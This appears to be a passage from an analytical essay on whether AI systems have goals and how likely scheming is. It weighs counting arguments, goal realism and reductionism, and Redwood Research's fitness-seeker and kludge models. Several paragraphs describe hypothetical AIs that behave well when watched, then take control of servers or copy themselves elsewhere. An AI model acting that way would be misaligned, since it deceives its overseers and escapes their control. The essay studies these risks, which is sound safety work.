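The phrase "likely to encounter" causes more trouble in arguments about risk. The CoinRun agent behaved correctly in every level it was likely to encounter in training. Another commenter on the essay pointed to human birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Human desires led to plenty of children in the conditions where they evolved, but often don't in modern conditions. Similarly, a schemer would behave well in training and badly when it got an opportunity that training never offered. Good behaviour in likely situations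 is reassuring only if those situations include such opportunities.

### Whether goals supervene on behaviour

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope respond to reductionists who might prefer to identify goals with brain states, or with a network's weights, and leave out behaviour. They claim that goals supervene on behaviour, because an agent's goal can't change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. When X supervenes on Y, they say, people generally take this as a sign that Y is lower-level. They find it less clear that goals supervene on brain states alone, since a change in someone's surroundings might change their goals. They admit that the argument isn't airtight.

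The footnote's argument has a serious flaw because causes can supervene on their possible effects. Suppose that any two different viruses would produce different symptoms in some possible patient. Viruses would then supervene on the symptoms they could produce, but the virus would still explain the symptoms, not the other way round. Besides, a network's behaviour supervenes on its weights and inputs. By the footnote's own rule, the weights are therefore lower-level than the behaviour, so the behaviour does not come first.

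"Behaviour" here also includes what an agent would do in situations that never arise, which nobody can observe. If the CoinRun agent would run past a coin in a level that nobody has built, that is because of its weights. To learn about behaviour in this broad sense, a researcher may have to study the network's internal structure.

The claim that goals supervene on behaviour is open to doubt, since selection theories allow identical networks with different histories to have different goals. Belrose and Pope reply that a change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. That is fair if we only want to predict what the networks will do, but it doesn't show that selection theories are false.

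Even if goals supervene on behaviour, they might still be real and have effects. Behaviour itself supervenes on physical facts, yet nobody concludes from this that agents never do anything. An argument that goals have no effects would also need something like Kim's exclusion principle, and even Kim thought that goals cause behaviour.

### Views that the two labels leave out

Defenders of autonomy reject both goal realism and goal reductionism as Belrose and Pope define them. Hearts are not fundamental, since biologists can explain what a heart does by its cells. But a doctor who says a man fainted because his heart stopped is doing more than sorting the man's movements into patterns. On the autonomy view, goals similarly depend on weights and training, but they help to explain behaviour, and observers can be wrong about them. As another commenter pointed out, a reductive physicalist who identifies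 a goal with an internal mechanism doesn't fit either label.

Dennett is hard to place too. Belrose and Pope list him as a goal reductionist, along with Rosenberg, Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, objected that Dennett had criticised behaviourism and expected explanations of goals and beliefs to mention internal states. Dennett himself described his view in different ways. Stich recalled in 1988, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, that about ten years earlier Dennett had begun to call his view "instrumentalism", which treats a theory as a tool for making predictions. But *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon (that apparently makes me a realist)".

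Dennett agrees with Belrose and Pope that we find goals in patterns of behaviour and not in an internal slot. But he counts these patterns as real, so he would not say that a system's goals depend on our decision to interpret it as having them. The Churchlands and Rosenberg hold the much more radical view, noted by Belrose and Pope, that our mental states are not truly about anything.

The patterns Dennett has in mind are a weak basis for predicting disaster. In the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah grants that treating an AI as an agent might let us predict its behaviour in every situation we have seen. None of those situations involved human extinction, so we need a further reason to expect the same method to work when it predicts extinction. Shah suggests looking for one in the details of how the AI works or in empirical evidence. The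 same objection applies to optimists who expect an AI's good behaviour to continue just because it fits a pattern.

Carlsmith replied to the essay that its reductionism might not capture explicit plans. Someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York represents both the goal and how the ticket will help achieve it. Carlsmith agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in some thin sense, but thought that an AI that reasoned like a strategic person would have goals in a fuller sense. Belrose has called goals somewhat useful fictions, but also said that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much explicit planning future AIs will do, and what they will plan for.

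### What to count

Carlsmith also replied that the parody doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, Chinese is a sensible guess. We then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that counting options can mislead us about Bob, but it tells us little about what he likes to eat. Similarly, to conclude anything about schemers from the fact that networks generalise, we would need to know what training favours and whether schemers lack it.

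Belrose and Pope offer some evidence against scheming. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. They also say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. The first argument is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, since they can carry out a long chain one step at a time. Both arguments are about networks and training, and a goal realist could accept them.

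Other critics, including Evan Hubinger, thought the parody should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions, because training adjusts weights and many different settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network is a program of exactly 1,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes 200 bits and the other 800 have no effect, 2⁸⁰⁰ programs follow the rule. If a table of memorised sums takes 900 bits, at most 2¹⁰⁰ programs contain it, even if every setting of the last 100 bits gives different wrong answers to new sums. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect that the network will learn to add, whereas counting functions led us to expect that it would memorise sums.

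In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes defended the counting argument for schemers by comparing the lengths of specifications. He argued that "The goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and that the random bits will almost never spell "helpfulness". Training would not correct this, he argued, because a capable AI with nearly any goal would see that it should give the right answers for now. Byrnes limited the argument to AIs that can plan a deception, and said that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this sort of scheming.

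This version again assumes a goal slot, a place in the network where almost any content would direct all its planning. Random bits can serve as a goal only if the network has such a place. In a tangle of heuristics, random changes would be more likely to make the heuristics worse than to produce a new goal. Another participant asked what the counting still contributes once we give simpler possibilities more weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

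*Counting arguments in AI safety*, from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why people reach such different answers. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

| How we choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
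|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

In Bertrand's paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Similarly, we can't say how likely a "random" goal is to be dangerous until we know how training produces goals.

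Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. One commenter objected that almost any way of distributing probability over goals would give friendly goals only a small share. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. This is a good answer to the claim that rarity settles the matter, but it doesn't show that training favours friendly goals. The author says we don't know how hard it would be to make training do so.

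Researchers have since tried to describe the selection process itself. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the principle that we should expect an AI to have motivations whose resulting behaviour causes training to select them. In January 2026, Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* described three families of motivation that could do very well by this standard. Fitness-seekers want to do well in training, or want something closely tied to it. Schemers want something they can get later by doing well in training. Kludges are mixtures of motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

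A kludge is much like the bundle of heuristics that Belrose and Pope describe. They present the bundle as an account of what goals are in general, but here the kludge is one hypothesis about what training might produce, and evidence could count for or against it. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), the misalignment in current systems is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The difference matters because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, AIs that behave almost identically in training may do radically different things afterwards, depending on their motivations.

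### What depends on the view of goals

Suppose a company has an AI that behaved well in every test, and wants to know whether it would still behave well if it controlled the company's servers and nobody was watching. The answer depends on the AI's weights and on the new situation. A reductionist might ask which of the AI's heuristics the situation would bring into play, and a realist might ask what the AI wants and whether it would see a chance to get it. Both can run the same experiments, such as changing the training data, staging a fake opportunity or altering the network's activations, and their disagreement about goals alone gives them no reason to expect different results.

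Neither goal realism nor goal reductionism settles how likely scheming is. A reductionist can believe that an AI behaves well when watched and takes control when it can, because that is a pattern of behaviour. A realist can believe that training nearly always produces harmless goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's 25%, even allowing for the conditions attached to that figure. The gap comes mainly from different expectations about training.

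A person's view of goals affects which evidence they look for first. Belrose and Pope recommend replacing questions about an AI's goals with questions about the behaviour in its training data. This works well when the data illustrate a single pattern, but the CoinRun data fitted two. A realist is more likely to look for an internal state that guides the AI's choices, and someone who thinks that selection determines goals will study what the training rewarded. Someone who studies only behaviour may miss an internal state that has not yet affected anything the AI does, but a researcher who is sure there must be one underlying goal may spend years looking for it in an AI that has only a collection of habits.

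The choice of view also affects whether the question of an AI's true goal has a determinate answer. Imagine an AI that helps its users in almost every situation but occasionally copies itself to another server. Someone who pictures a goal slot will ask whether the helpfulness hides a different goal, and if the AI has such a slot, there may well be an answer. If a tangle of heuristics produces both kinds of behaviour, there may be no fact about which behaviour shows what the AI really wants, just as there may be no fact about whether a man who is gentle with his friends and cruel to waiters is really kind. A defender of autonomy can accept either conclusion, depending on what researchers find in the AI. In both cases, the company needs to find out which situations lead the AI to copy itself.
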